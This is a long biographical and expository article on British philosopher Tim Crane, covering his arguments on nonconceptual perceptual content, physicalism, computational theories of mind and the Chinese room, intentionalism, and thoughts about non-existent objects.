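# Tim Crane: the career and work of a philosopher of mind

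## Education, the Cambridge doctorate and the first papers (1981–1992)

Tim Crane (born 1962) is a British philosopher of mind who works mainly on how thoughts and experiences come to be about things. He has worked on this subject since his doctorate, and told Richard Marshall in an interview for the magazine *3:AM* that he was sometimes embarrassed to be still working on it. He is Professor of Philosophy at Central European University in Vienna, where by August 2025 he was also Pro-Rector.

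### Intentionality, content and physicalism

Intentionality is the mind's directedness on things, as when someone thinks about Saturn or fears the neighbour's dog. The mind can also be directed on something that does not exist, as when a child thinks about Father Christmas. The term is technical and has little to do with doing something on purpose.

Content is the way a mental state represents things as being. If two people look at the same dog, and one thinks it is dangerous while the other thinks it wants to play, their thoughts have the same object but different contents. Because a thought has content, it can be right or wrong. If the dog bites, the first person was right.

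Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or wholly fixed by the physical. A physicalist holds that a toothache either is something going on in the nerves and brain or must exist once all the physical facts are in place. People who reject physicalism need not believe in souls. They can accept that a person is made only of atoms and still hold that the person has some properties, such as being in pain, that physics does not cover. Crane took roughly this position in his early papers.

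### Durham, York and Cambridge

Crane went to Durham in 1981 to study English literature but soon changed to philosophy. He told Marshall that he had no talent for the eloquence of the best literature students and that his first-year essay on Keats was "terrible". Analytic philosophy's dry, pedantic manner suited him better. One of his teachers was the metaphysician E. J. Lowe, whom he later named among the inspirations for his view that people and animals are real unities in nature. According to his Academia Europaea member's page, *Tim Crane*, he received a BA from Durham in 1984, an MA from York in 1985, and a PhD from Cambridge in 1989. His Cambridge college was Peterhouse, and his thesis was titled "The Content and Causation of Thought".

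Hugh Mellor and Jeremy Butterfield supervised Crane's doctorate. Mellor (1938–2020), a chemical engineer turned metaphysician, held one of Cambridge's two established chairs in philosophy from 1986. Butterfield had taken his own doctorate under Mellor. Both commented on the first paper Crane published from Peterhouse.

In *Hugh Mellor*, a memoir for the British Academy, Crane (2025) describes Mellor as a dedicated and tough teacher who gave hours to each research student and was quick to spot waffle. The meetings "could be exhausting and depressing, but also inspiring". Mellor was harder on visiting speakers, and the research students of the 1980s coined a verb, to *hughmellorate*, for showing a guest that their paper is completely worthless. In an earlier *Hugh Mellor*, a portrait for the Cambridge faculty newsletter, Crane recalled Butterfield explaining in a lecture that Mellor would never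 tell you he believed something, but would express the belief by telling you it was true.

Crane says that he and the others mainly learned a way of working, which was to say what is true without fuss and to respect the known facts without being slavish about science. He and Mellor both opposed physicalism, and Mellor liked to argue against it with examples from ordinary science. When a philosopher declared that temperature "just is" the motion of molecules, Mellor would point out that this fails for solids, plasmas and empty space.

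Crane did not share many of Mellor's views. Mellor had no patience with questions about the nature of philosophy, and he disliked Wittgenstein's later style and the reverence for him. Crane told Marshall that he had learned from Wittgenstein to tolerate the diversity of phenomena, although he found most Wittgensteinians dogmatic. Mellor's best-known book on time rests on a proof that the distinction between past, present and future is incoherent. In the memoir, Crane calls this use of the proof implausible and wonders why Mellor never answered a well-known objection from 1933. He thinks that the arguments in Mellor's books are mostly rhetorical and that the books' value lies in the picture of the world they present. He also writes that none of Mellor's many doctoral students, himself included, counts as a disciple. Evidence of Crane's own independence was published a year before he received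 his doctorate.

### The waterfall

Beliefs involve concepts. Nobody can believe that something is a cathode ray tube without having the concept of a cathode ray tube. It is much less clear whether seeing works the same way. Christopher Peacocke had held in 1983 that it does, so that a person can have an experience with a given content only if they have the concepts that make up that content. In *The Waterfall Illusion*, Crane (1988) used an old optical illusion to argue against this view.

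After a person stares at a waterfall for a while, a stone beside it seems to move in the opposite direction to the water. A spiral on a record turntable has the same effect when the turntable stops. Yet the stone does not seem to change position against the background, so it looks both moving and still. John Frisby wrote "What we see is logically impossible!" in a book on vision that Crane quotes.

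Crane first distinguishes the waterfall illusion from the more familiar Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured the lines believes they are equal, but they still look unequal. That conflict is between a belief and an experience, whereas the conflict in the waterfall illusion is within a single experience.

He then needs a test for telling concepts apart, and takes one in the spirit of Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic. Two concepts are different if a rational person could judge that something falls under the first and also judge that it does not fall under the second. A person who has never heard of chemistry may judge that a glass contains water and deny that it contains H2O. So *water* and *H2O* are different concepts, although the stuff is the same. If experiences consist of concepts, as Peacocke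 thought, the same test should apply to them, and the argument runs:

1. Two concepts F and G are different if someone can, at one time, experience a thing as F and as not G.
2. In the waterfall illusion someone experiences the stone as moving and as not moving.
3. So the concept at work in the first half of the experience differs from the concept at work in the second.
4. But there is only one concept here, *moving*.

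Crane resolves the conflict by giving up the assumption that experience consists of concepts at all. On his view, the content of experience is nonconceptual, meaning that a person can have an experience without possessing the concepts needed to state its content.

He did not think this decisive, and he considered three replies. The first is that the two halves alternate very fast, as the two aspects of a drawn cube do when it flips, but he found that this misdescribed how the illusion looks. The second is that two concepts are involved, say "intrinsically moving" and "not moving relative to other objects". But the spiral would still produce the effect if the whole turntable were travelling through space, so relations to other objects are irrelevant. The third is to drop the Fregean test, which he thought too drastic.

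That last answer is the argument's weak point. The test suits judgement because a rational person does not knowingly judge that a thing both is and is not so. Crane himself suggests that perception may be a "sub-rational" process to which this standard does not apply. A defender of Peacocke can agree, keep the test for judgement but drop it for experience (step 1), and still hold that experiences consist of concepts. Dropping the test only for experience is much less drastic than giving it up everywhere, and Crane does not rule it out.

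Mellor's reply directly followed the paper in the June 1988 issue of *Analysis*. He asked how the experience could be contradictory unless it presented the stone as both F and not F, and how it could do that without containing the concept F. He also proposed that seeing that something *is moving* and seeing that it *has moved* are two abilities, since we notice that a clock's hour hand has moved without ever seeing it move. On his account, the mechanism for the first ability signals motion in the illusion and the mechanism for the second signals none, so the perceiver has two experiences. Each has a consistent content and inclines the perceiver to a belief.

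In *Concepts in Perception*, a reply in the same issue, Crane (1988) conceded that there might well be two mechanisms, but not that perceptions are inclinations to believe. Ordinary inclinations go away when conclusive evidence comes in against them, whereas the stone still looks as if it is moving however well one knows that it is not. To show how a state can have content without concepts, he gave the example of a thermometer, which can indicate that it is 70 degrees without possessing the concept of a degree. He argued that the visual system is in states of that kind, and that a person acquires concepts of what they see only in forming beliefs about it.

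The argument depends on taking Frisby's description of the illusion at face value. Illusions Index's *Waterfall Illusion* traces that description to some psychologists of the 1960s and 1970s, and leaves open whether it is right. Serrano (2020), in *Conceptualism and Contradictory Experiences*, defends conceptualism by arguing that the content of the illusion is not really contradictory. That a philosopher in Buenos Aires was still answering Crane's six-page paper after three decades is some evidence of its standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* lists the paper as an early use of the notion of nonconceptual content for what a person experiences, as distinct from what goes on in subsystems of the brain.

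### What it takes to possess a concept

In 1988 Crane admitted that he owed an account of what it is to possess a concept, and he supplied one in 1992 in *The nonconceptual content of experience*. The paper starts with a child and a scientist looking at the same cathode ray tube. The child lacks the concept of a cathode ray tube, but the tube surely looks the same to both of them in some respect. Otherwise it would be hard to explain how the child could later learn to recognise such tubes.

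Crane holds that a state has nonconceptual content if a subject can be in it without possessing the concepts one would use to specify that content. A tree with 70 rings, for example, carries the information that it is 70 years old without having the concept of a year, which a person would need in order to believe that they are 70. He rejects defining nonconceptual content as content that does not have concepts as its parts, because theories of vision attribute states with structured contents to the visual system, and nobody supposes that the parts of those contents are concepts the perceiver has.

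On this account, possessing a concept is a matter of inference. Someone who believes that cheese is nutritious must also believe that it is edible and, arguably, that it comes from milk, or the belief would not be about cheese. Crane distinguishes three kinds of tie between a belief and the rest of the mind: ties of logic, ties of meaning like those in the cheese example, and ties to evidence. Concepts are the recurring parts of beliefs that we need to explain these ties. If experiences lack these ties, there is no reason to say that they contain concepts.

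Crane argues that perceptions lack three features of beliefs. First, people do not revise them in response to evidence. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. It is absurd to say "I believe that it is raining, but it is not", but "I see one line as longer, but it is not" makes sense. Second, one perception does not follow logically from another. A person who sees that a thing is red and, on another occasion, that it is round can infer a *belief* that it is both, but cannot infer a further perception. Third, what people believe commits them to other things they ought to believe, but nothing they see means that they ought to see something else. Crane uses the waterfall illusion again here as one piece of evidence among several, a role that suits it better.

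Mark Sainsbury had objected in discussion that nobody can see that a table is brown and rectangular without seeing that it is brown, which looks like the kind of structure Crane denies. Crane replied that seeing the brown table already includes seeing its actual size and shape, whereas someone can believe that there is a brown table next door without knowing whether it is round. On this view, perception has structure, but its structure is more like a picture's than a sentence's.

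This reply fits badly with the end of the same paper, where Crane explains how seeing leads to believing by saying that the whole content carries over unchanged (I see that *p*, and so I believe that *p*). If the content of the seeing is much more specific than that of the belief, some of it must be lost, and he does not say how. Peacocke, who had by then changed his mind, was developing a detailed theory of perceptual content as a way of filling out the space around the perceiver with colours, shapes and other properties. Crane said this theory was compatible with his own more general account. He did not stay with the topic, and two decades later he told Marshall that he would not like to be talking about nonconceptual content in another twenty years.

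### "There is No Question of Physicalism"

According to Academia Europaea, Crane was a research assistant at King's College London in 1989–90 and then became a lecturer at University College London. In April 1990 the journal *Mind* published *There is No Question of Physicalism*, which he had written with his former supervisor, Mellor. They complained that physicalists had never said clearly what they were claiming.

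Physicalists hold that the world contains just what physics describes, which could mean either today's physics or the true and complete physics of the future. If it means today's, physicalism is almost certainly false, because today's physics is incomplete. A physicalist in 1900 who trusted the physics of the time would have had to deny that neutrons exist. If it means the physics of the future, nobody knows what that will include. If that physics needs mental properties, they will count as physical by definition, so physicalism would be safe from refutation but have almost no content.

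Physicalists cannot avoid the dilemma by defining the physical as what is reducible to physics, the most obvious feature that physics and chemistry might share and psychology lack. The reduction would still have to be to either present or future physics. Nobody has reduced psychology in practice, and insisting that it must be reducible in principle assumes physicalism instead of defining it.

Crane and Mellor also deny that the mind must be physical because it has physical effects. Many physicalists infer that decisions must be physical because decisions move arms and only something physical could do that. This inference would be natural if all causes worked by pushing, but physicists gave up that picture long ago, and Crane and Mellor find nothing in the notion of a cause that excludes mental causes. Crane still holds this view, and was not persuaded by the later argument that the physical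 world is causally closed, so that whatever has physical effects must itself be physical.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson had argued that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical, because we ascribe beliefs by standards of rationality that have no counterpart in physics. Crane and Mellor replied that the laws need not be strict. Laws in physics may also give only probabilities, so requiring strict laws would disqualify much of physics along with psychology. They accepted that there could be laws connecting mind and body, but denied that this makes the mind physical.

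Philip Pettit took up the challenge in *A definition of physicalism* (1993). His definition has four parts: there are microphysical entities, they constitute everything, there are microphysical laws, and these govern everything. On this definition, a belief or a thunderstorm is physical if microphysical entities make it up and their laws determine how it behaves, even if no physics book mentions it.

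In *Reply to Pettit*, Crane (1993) conceded that there is a question of physicalism after all and that "Mellor and I exaggerated", since a dualist like Descartes, who believes in immaterial minds with no parts, must deny that microphysical entities constitute everything. He then questioned what "constitute" means. If it means that a person's parts are all physical, he and Mellor agree, but they are not physicalists, since a thing with only physical parts may also have mental properties. If it means that mental properties *are* physical properties, that is the old identity theory, which Pettit did not want to rely on. Pettit might say instead that physical properties "realise" mental ones, as a particular piece of steel fills the role of a corkscrew. Crane replied that if physics includes that role, the role is trivially physical, and if it doesn't, the world contains more than physics describes.

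Pettit also held that the microphysical laws are enough to fix the laws governing larger things. Crane asked how they could be, since psychology cannot be deduced from physics by logic alone and Pettit did not claim a reduction. If a further set of laws connects the two levels, those laws involve mental properties and so do not belong to physics, as Crane and Mellor had believed from the start.

Crane has the stronger argument about laws, because Pettit needed to explain the connection and the definition does not. But the concession about Descartes weakens Crane's case more than he allows. The dilemma of 1990 depended on the doctrine being nearly empty, and a doctrine that a dualist must deny is not empty. By the time he spoke to Marshall, Crane had changed his objection. Physicalism in its now standard form holds that any minimal physical duplicate of our world would duplicate it in every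 respect. Crane calls this a very strong claim and objects that the evidence shows only that mind and body go together by law, which is not enough to know whether the claim is true.

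## University College London and the Institute of Philosophy (1990–2009)

Crane joined University College London (UCL) as a lecturer in 1990. According to Academia Europaea, he became a reader in 1996 and a professor in 2002. He was head of department by January 2009, when the philosophy blog Leiter Reports announced his next move in *Crane from UCL to Cambridge*. He published his first two books in these years, both of them introductions that take sides.

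### The Mechanical Mind

Crane wrote *The Mechanical Mind* (1995), a book about mental representation, for readers who knew no philosophy. In the opening chapter, *The mechanical world picture*, he asks how a state of his mind, such as his belief that President Nixon visited China, can be about Nixon or China. The question is harder if the mind is a kind of machine, because the workings of a machine such as a clock are not about anything.

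Crane calls anything a machine, or mechanism, if its behaviour has causes and follows regular laws. Descartes thought that animals were mechanisms in this sense but that the human mind was not. In *Consciousness and the mechanical mind*, the last chapter of the second edition, Crane calls it "overwhelmingly plausible" that the mind is a causal mechanism with effects in behaviour. This view is distinct from physicalism, which he and Mellor had attacked in 1990. A psychologist can look for laws of the mind without expecting to derive them from physics, and accepting that the physical facts determine all the others does not explain how thinking works.

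The computational theory of mind is the bolder claim that thinking consists in processing representations by formal rules, as a computer does. Thomas Hobbes had a version of it in 1651, when he wrote that reason is nothing but reckoning, by which he meant adding and subtracting.

Crane defines a computer as a device that processes representations in a systematic way. It follows an algorithm, a method in which each step is definite and the result comes after finitely many steps. The simplest model is Alan Turing's imaginary machine, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time, and has a table of instructions for each state.

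The important word in Crane's definition is "representations". A planet's path fits an equation, and anyone who knows the planet's position, its velocity and the forces on it can use that equation to work out where it will be next week. The planet itself doesn't work anything out, because nothing in it stands for the numbers. A pocket calculator also fits an equation, but it has states that stand for numbers. When someone uses it to add 7 and 5, it goes into a state that stands for 12. In Crane's terms, the planet only *instantiates* a function, while the calculator *computes* one.

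According to the reader's notes in *General Computability*, Crane holds that a program that modeled everything a person does would show only that the person instantiates a function. Forecasters model storms on computers, but that doesn't make a storm a computer. To show that people compute, scientists would have to find representations inside them and show that thinking operates on those representations. Crane's definition of a computer already mentions representation, so computation cannot explain what representation is. Some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, have since defined computing without representation, and they need not accept that conclusion.

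Crane also distinguishes two questions that people often confuse. The first, "Can a computer think?", is about whether anything could think simply by being a computer. The second, "Is the mind a computer?", is about whether human thinking works by computation. Someone could hold that the mind does a good deal of computing, such as working out the grammar of a sentence, and still deny that computing alone would make anything a thinker. Engineers might also build a thinking computer that worked quite differently from a human mind.

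### The Chinese room

Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of artificial intelligence, argued that thinking depends on know-how that no set of rules can capture. People know how to behave in a restaurant but cannot list the rules they are following. Defenders of the computational theory reply that the processes they describe were never supposed to be open to introspection. Crane accepts this reply but finds it somewhat unsatisfactory, because the same people argue for their theory from common-sense observations about how minds seem to us.

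John Searle's objection is more famous. In *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980), he imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching some of the symbols with others. He knows no Chinese and matches the symbols by shape alone. People outside pass in questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word. Searle argued that he is doing just what a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program is not enough for understanding. In *Can computers think*, he called his target "strong AI", the view that the brain is a digital computer and the mind is its program.

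One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole room understands Chinese, although the man in it does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. Paul and Patricia Churchland replied with the story of a man in a dark room who waves a magnet about, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. They thought Searle's imagination had misled him in the same way.

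Crane thinks that Searle more or less assumes what he set out to prove, that thinking is more than manipulating symbols, but that the assumption is true. If the man who had memorised the rules went to live among Chinese speakers, he would soon learn what the symbols meant. The symbols may therefore come to mean something if the outside world can affect the room, but anyone who says this has admitted that the symbols and rules were not enough. Crane concludes that "reasoning is not just reckoning". This counts against the idea that a program alone could think, but it leaves open whether a computer that could see, move and learn from its surroundings might do so.

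### The language of thought and the break with Fodor

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor developed the computational theory in the most detail. According to his language of thought hypothesis, the mind's representations have a sentence-like structure, in an inner code called Mentalese. Someone who can think that Anthony loves Cleopatra can also think that Cleopatra loves Anthony, which is what one would expect if thoughts, like sentences, have parts that can change places.

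The hypothesis also helps explain how a mechanism could reason. "Anthony is brave and Cleopatra is rich" implies that Anthony is brave. A machine can draw this conclusion by finding the symbol for "and" and copying whatever is to its left. It doesn't need to know what bravery is, and this rule will never take it from a truth to a falsehood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, the insight behind Turing's machine was that a mechanism can duplicate any operation that is sensitive only to the form of symbols.

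Fodor's hypothesis assumes that the symbol for Anthony stands for Anthony, but doesn't explain why. Many philosophers of the 1980s hoped to explain this through causes, just as smoke means fire because fire causes it. Crane's encyclopedia entry on intentionality identifies error as their main difficulty. If a horse sets off someone's symbol for cows on a dark night, the person has plainly made a mistake. But if the symbol stands for whatever regularly sets it off, it stands for both cows and horses in the dark, which wrongly implies that the person made no mistake. By the second edition Crane had concluded that such attempts fail, and that representation may be a basic notion that nobody can define in other terms.

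He told Marshall that he had begun as "something of a follower of Fodor" and that the book was originally a defence of many Fodorian ideas. The biography that Peterhouse later published calls the second edition (2003) "more critical than the first". In it he added a chapter on consciousness and a section on modularity, Fodor's idea that some mental systems, such as vision, work largely in isolation from the rest of the mind. In the third edition he added a chapter on how far thinking depends on the body and its surroundings, and made "A non-reductive approach" a separate chapter.

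Crane came to think that the language of thought was very speculative and that computational models of the mind may be only models. He told Marshall that he now found the search for a theory of content "uninteresting", then corrected himself: "I guess I mean 'a failure'". He credited Robert Cummins with seeing much of this in the 1980s, and regretted neglecting Daniel Dennett.

Crane has moved closer to Fodor on one point, and now thinks him "dead right" that representation is more basic than inference or practical ability. This is hard to reconcile with Crane's 1992 paper, which explained having a concept in terms of the inferences a person is ready to make.

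Sources disagree about the date of the third edition of *The Mechanical Mind*. A bookseller's listing gives the release date as 30 November 2015, while the library catalogue WorldCat and Crane's profile at Central European University (CEU) give 2016. Publishers often put the next year's date on a book that comes out late in the year, which would explain the difference. Some sources give 2014, which is too early. Searle called an earlier edition the best simple introduction to the computational theory that he knew.

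### Elements of Mind and the mark of the mental

While writing his 1998 encyclopedia entry, Crane was drawn to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano's idea that intentionality is the mark of the mental, meaning that all mental phenomena have it and nothing else does. He often discussed this with a UCL colleague, Mike Martin, who one day told him, "it sounds like you want to defend intentionalism". Intentionalism is the view that all mental states, including conscious sensations, are forms of intentionality.

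Most other philosophers of mind thought Brentano's thesis that all mental phenomena are intentional was obviously false. In *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, Crane (1998) asked why Brentano would have believed it if a moment's attention to one's own mind refutes it, and whether his inner life had been different from everyone else's.

Crane worked out his position in *Elements of Mind* (2001), another introductory book. On his analysis, an intentional state has a subject, a mode and a content. The subject is the person or animal in that state. The mode is the kind of state, such as believing, wanting or fearing. The content is what the subject believes, wants or fears, in the particular way the state presents it. So two people who fear the same dog can have fears that differ in content, just as their thoughts about it can.

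The object is not part of the state, because it may not exist. A child waiting for Father Christmas is not related to him, since a relation requires both of its terms to exist. A content also need not be true or false. When someone tells you to pick a number from one to ten, you may simply think of seven, which is neither true nor false. Crane takes this example from Victor Caston.

Pain is the obvious difficulty, because most people would say that a pain in the ankle isn't about anything. Colin McGinn had argued that we distinguish a visual experience from what it is an experience of, but make no such distinction for pain. Brentano answered that the pain itself is an inner object of which the sufferer is aware. Crane says that to feel a pain is to be aware of a part of one's body, not of an inner object.

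Crane argues from where pains are felt that they are directed on parts of the body. An ache in the hand feels as if it is in the hand, and nobody can attend to the ache without attending to the hand. This would be hard to explain if the ache were a separate mental object. People who feel pain in a limb they have lost feel that their body extends further than it does, not that the pain is hovering in the air beyond the stump. Their pain is therefore directed on something that does not exist. Crane also considers a sleeper whom a pain seems to wake. If the pain came before the awareness of it, the two must be different things. He answers that an unconscious event in the brain may have woken the sleeper and then given rise to the pain.

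This is a good case for saying that pain is directed on the body, but a weaker one for saying that nothing more is involved, since warmth or pressure can be felt in the same ankle. In 1998 Crane defended only the claim that every mental state is intentional, whatever other properties it may have. He went further in the book. In *Summary of Elements of Mind* (2004), he denies that perception has any qualia, meaning conscious qualities that are not directed on anything, and explains the character of a pain by its mode and content together. Michael Tye had proposed that pains represent damage to the body, but Crane objects that a headache need not suggest damage.

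The mode must then explain much of the difference between an ache and a feeling of warmth, and Crane says little about how it does so. A believer in qualia can reply that a "painful mode" of feeling one's ankle is only a new name for the quality of hurting. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Aspects of Psychologism*, Crane kept this view in later work, arguing that a state's "entire intentional nature", including its mode, fixes its conscious character.

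Searle had raised another exception, the anxiety of someone who is anxious about nothing in particular. Crane replied in 1998 that people cannot always say what their states of mind are about. He did not want to say that such a state is simply about its cause, since a drug can make a person hate somebody without being what they hate. Following Jean-Paul Sartre, he suggested that emotions are ways of apprehending the world. The world seems threatening to an anxious person and pointless to a depressed person.

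Crane also argued that Searle would have to explain anxiety by a quality that is not directed at anything, and that such a quality could just as well have accompanied contentment. Someone could then be contented while feeling exactly as an anxious person feels, which is hard to believe. But Searle could answer that this feeling is part of what anxiety is, so nobody who had it would count as contented. By 2004 Crane said he did not yet have a developed view of emotions and moods.

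*The Mark of the Mental*, a later paper against intentionalism, describes Crane's position as a "watered-down" version of Brentano's thesis, on which everything mental is intentional but other things might be too. That is fair to the book, where he defends only the claim that everything mental is intentional. He also believes that only the mental is intentional, and had argued for this in 1998.

### The causal closure argument

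*Elements of Mind* has a second theme, the relation between mind and body. By the time Crane wrote the book, physicalists relied on an argument from causes, which David Papineau of King's College London had developed in more detail than anyone else Crane knew. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Mental states have physical effects. A decision can make an arm go up.
2. Every physical effect has a physical cause that is enough to bring it about.
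3. Our movements do not regularly have two independent causes, each of them enough.
4. So the mental cause is itself a physical cause.

The second step is the causal closure of physics, which Papineau supports mainly with evidence from the history of science. Over the twentieth century, physiologists studied nerves and cells in great detail and found no sign of special mental or vital forces.

Crane's alternative is emergentism. He holds that mental properties are new features of the world with their own causal powers, and that they depend on the brain through laws of nature. He points out that many physicalists do not accept the conclusion that mental states are identical with brain states, so they too must explain how a decision can move an arm. He discusses one way of denying closure in the book, and he told Marshall that he couldn't see why any plausible reading of the principle should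 rule out mental causes.

Papineau's argument depends on the words "enough to bring it about". If every physical effect merely has *some* physical cause, a decision can be a further cause of the same movement and the argument fails. To keep mental causes distinct, Crane must either deny the stronger principle or accept that our movements have two sufficient causes. If he denies it, something must happen in the brain that the physical causes do not fully account for. Nobody has traced all the causes of a single decision, so this is possible, but the evidence so far favours Papineau.

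Crane thinks that consciousness counts against physicalism. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary physical replica of a person that has no consciousness. If zombies are possible, then a person's physical make-up is not enough for consciousness, and physicalism is false. In the chapter he added to *The Mechanical Mind* in 2003, Crane advised physicalists to look for a hidden incoherence in the idea of a zombie, but said he thought there was none. An emergentist can accept that zombies are possible, because the laws that connect brains with consciousness might have been different.

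In the same chapter, Crane imagines Louis, who knows all the science of wine and tasting but has never drunk wine. When Louis first tastes Château Latour, he learns what it tastes like. Frank Jackson had concluded from a case like this that physicalism is false. Crane draws the more modest conclusion that there are truths we cannot learn from science, and he thinks physicalists should agree.

### The Institute of Philosophy

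When *Elements of Mind* came out, Crane was also director of the Philosophy Programme at the University of London's School of Advanced Study, according to the book's note on the author. The Institute of Philosophy replaced the programme in 2005, and Crane became the institute's first director.

A private donation, matched by the University of London, made the Institute possible, according to Fundit's *Institute of Philosophy*. Its purpose is to support research in philosophy and make it available as widely as possible, inside and outside universities. The Institute is part of the School of Advanced Study and has its offices beside Senate House, the university's headquarters. Some biographies mistakenly place it at UCL, an easy error to make because UCL belongs to the same federal university and Crane was a professor there throughout.

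Academia Europaea describes the Institute of Philosophy as the first institute of its kind in Europe. In December 2006, while he was director, Crane deposited *Intentionality as the Mark of the Mental* in London Philosophy Papers, the Institute's collection in the School's online repository.

Crane stepped down in 2008, and Barry C. Smith succeeded him. Smith and his colleagues built up the Centre for the Study of the Senses, where philosophers work with scientists on taste and smell. Crane admires this work. He told Marshall that wine is a good practical example for anyone studying how experience depends on chemistry, because winemakers adjust the chemistry to change the experience.

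The Institute celebrated its twentieth anniversary at Senate House on 23 January 2026, with Crane and Smith among the speakers. In PhilEvents' *20th anniversary of the SAS Institute of Philosophy*, the organisers credited artists, technologists and scientists as well as philosophers with its achievements.

Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy of scientists and scholars, elected Crane a member in 2008. In its short biography of him, the academy counts his account of nonconceptual content and his revival of Brentano's theory of intentionality among his most important contributions.

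## The Knightbridge chair, editing and three books (2009–2017)

Crane returned to Cambridge in 2009 as Knightbridge Professor of Philosophy and a fellow of Peterhouse, his old college. The chair is named after John Knightbridge, a fellow of Peterhouse and Yorkshire vicar who died in 1677 and left fifty pounds a year for a professor of moral theology and casuistry, the art of applying moral rules to hard cases. Peterhouse dates the chair to 1683, but Crane dated the first appointment to 1682 in his inaugural lecture, *What is distinctive about human thought?* (2010).

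In the lecture, Crane also described the chair's less glorious years. Francis Barnes, an early holder, had two of the four votes at his own election because he was both Vice-Chancellor of the university and Master of Peterhouse. The other two electors opposed him, so he used his casting vote to elect himself, and he held the chair for twenty-five years. Peterhouse lost the chair in 1838. The philosophers who made it famous, including Henry Sidgwick, C. D. Broad and Bernard Williams, all came later.

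At Peterhouse Crane was Director of Studies in philosophy and taught undergraduates everything from logic to ethics. He also chaired the Faculty of Philosophy. In its newsletter, *Philosophy at Cambridge* (2013), he launched a campaign to raise money for graduate students, many of whom were struggling to support themselves. He also announced that Rae Langton and Richard Holton were coming from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as professors. Holton stood in as chair during Crane's sabbatical in 2014–15. In 2019 Langton, by then chair, wrote that Crane was "a hard act to follow".

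### Knowledge for its own sake

Crane gave his inaugural lecture on 1 December 2010. He argued that human thought differs from other animals' thought because people sometimes want knowledge for its own sake. A sailor learns about the stars to navigate, but an amateur star-gazer may just want to know how far away they are.

Some philosophers explain all thought by its usefulness. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1927 that a chicken believes a caterpillar to be poisonous if it avoids such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. Later philosophers, including Crane's old supervisor Mellor, developed this into a theory on which a belief is true in just those conditions in which actions based on it would succeed, that is, satisfy the person's desires. Crane thought there was a lot to be said for the theory, but that it failed for the star-gazer. The star-gazer desires a true belief about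 the stars, so the theory becomes circular, because it explains truth by success and this kind of success consists in having a true belief.

He then argued that anyone who seeks knowledge for its own sake must care about getting things right, and so needs the concept of error. Chimpanzees seemed to lack this concept. In an experiment by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, a low-ranking chimpanzee left food alone when a dominant one could see it, but took the food when a barrier blocked the dominant animal's view. So chimpanzees can tell when another animal is ignorant of something, but it is harder to tell that another animal is wrong. Children can usually do this from about the age of four, when they understand that someone who left the room before a marble was moved out of a box will think it is still there. Crane knew of no evidence that apes could pass this test.

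His other evidence came from pointing. Human infants point to ask for things, but also just to show somebody something. Some apes that have lived with people also point to ask for things, but researchers had never seen an ape point just to share an interest. Crane knew this work well, because from 2005 to 2008 he had belonged to a European research group on animal communication, with psychologists who studied apes, dogs, dolphins and parrots.

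In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed apes films of a person searching for something that had changed hiding places without his knowledge. The apes tended to look first at the place where he wrongly expected to find it. They may have anticipated his mistake without having the concept of error, but Crane could no longer say that there was no evidence that apes had it. Curiosity also need not involve the concept of error, since an animal could explore a new place out of curiosity without wondering whether it was right about it. The evidence from pointing avoids both problems and supports Crane's conclusion better.

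### Vulcan and *The Objects of Thought*

Crane's next book, *The Objects of Thought* (2013), is about thinking of things that do not exist. Any theory that the mind is always directed on something has to explain such thoughts. Crane had set out the problem in *What is the Problem of Non-Existence?* (2011) with an example from astronomy.

In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers then found that planet, Neptune. In 1859 he used much the same method to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. He postulated a planet between Mercury and the Sun, which he called Vulcan, but there is no such planet.

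It is nevertheless true that Le Verrier postulated Vulcan, which raises the question of what makes it true. Truth depends on how things are. "Mercury orbits the Sun" is true because Mercury and the Sun exist and one goes round the other, but Vulcan does not exist. Crane thinks that "Vulcan does not exist" is the easy case, since it is true simply because there is no Vulcan. The hard cases are truths about Vulcan that go beyond its nonexistence, such as that Le Verrier postulated it.

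The American philosopher W. V. Quine saw no difference between being and existing. For him, "there is something that Le Verrier postulated and that does not exist" contradicts itself, because "there is" already means "there exists". A follower of Quine might reword the sentence as "Le Verrier postulated that a planet orbits closer to the Sun than Mercury", which does not mention Vulcan. Mark Sainsbury holds that every simple sentence with a name that stands for nothing is false. Crane replies that "Le Verrier is thinking about Vulcan" is such a sentence and could well have been true. He also thinks Quine misdescribed ordinary language, because it is sensible to say "Some characters in the Bible existed and some did not".

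The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong went to the other extreme, arguing in 1904 that an object has the features we describe it as having whether or not it exists. The golden mountain is therefore made of gold, the round square is round, and Vulcan is a planet that does not exist. Crane thinks this is false. Le Verrier postulated something, but it does not follow that what he postulated is a planet. Crane also rejects the idea that non-existent things have some lesser kind of being, because a thing is either part of reality or nothing at all.

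Crane's own view has a precedent in Edmund Husserl, who studied with Brentano. Husserl wrote that he thinks of the god Jupiter just as he thinks of Bismarck, although Jupiter exists neither in the mind nor outside it. Crane similarly says that an object of thought is just whatever someone is thinking about, not a special kind of thing, and that some objects of thought have no being of any kind. He therefore distinguishes *being about* something from *referring* to it. Only reference requires the thing to exist, so Le Verrier's thoughts were about Vulcan but did not refer to it.

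In the book, Crane also explains which claims about such objects are true. Jacob's (2014) review, *The Objects of Thought*, describes Crane's distinction between two kinds of property. Only an existing thing can be a planet or a horse, but a thing can be postulated, mythical or famous merely because people represent it in a certain way. So Vulcan is not a planet, but it is a postulated planet. This is true because of what Le Verrier believed, and the explanation doesn't require Vulcan to exist.

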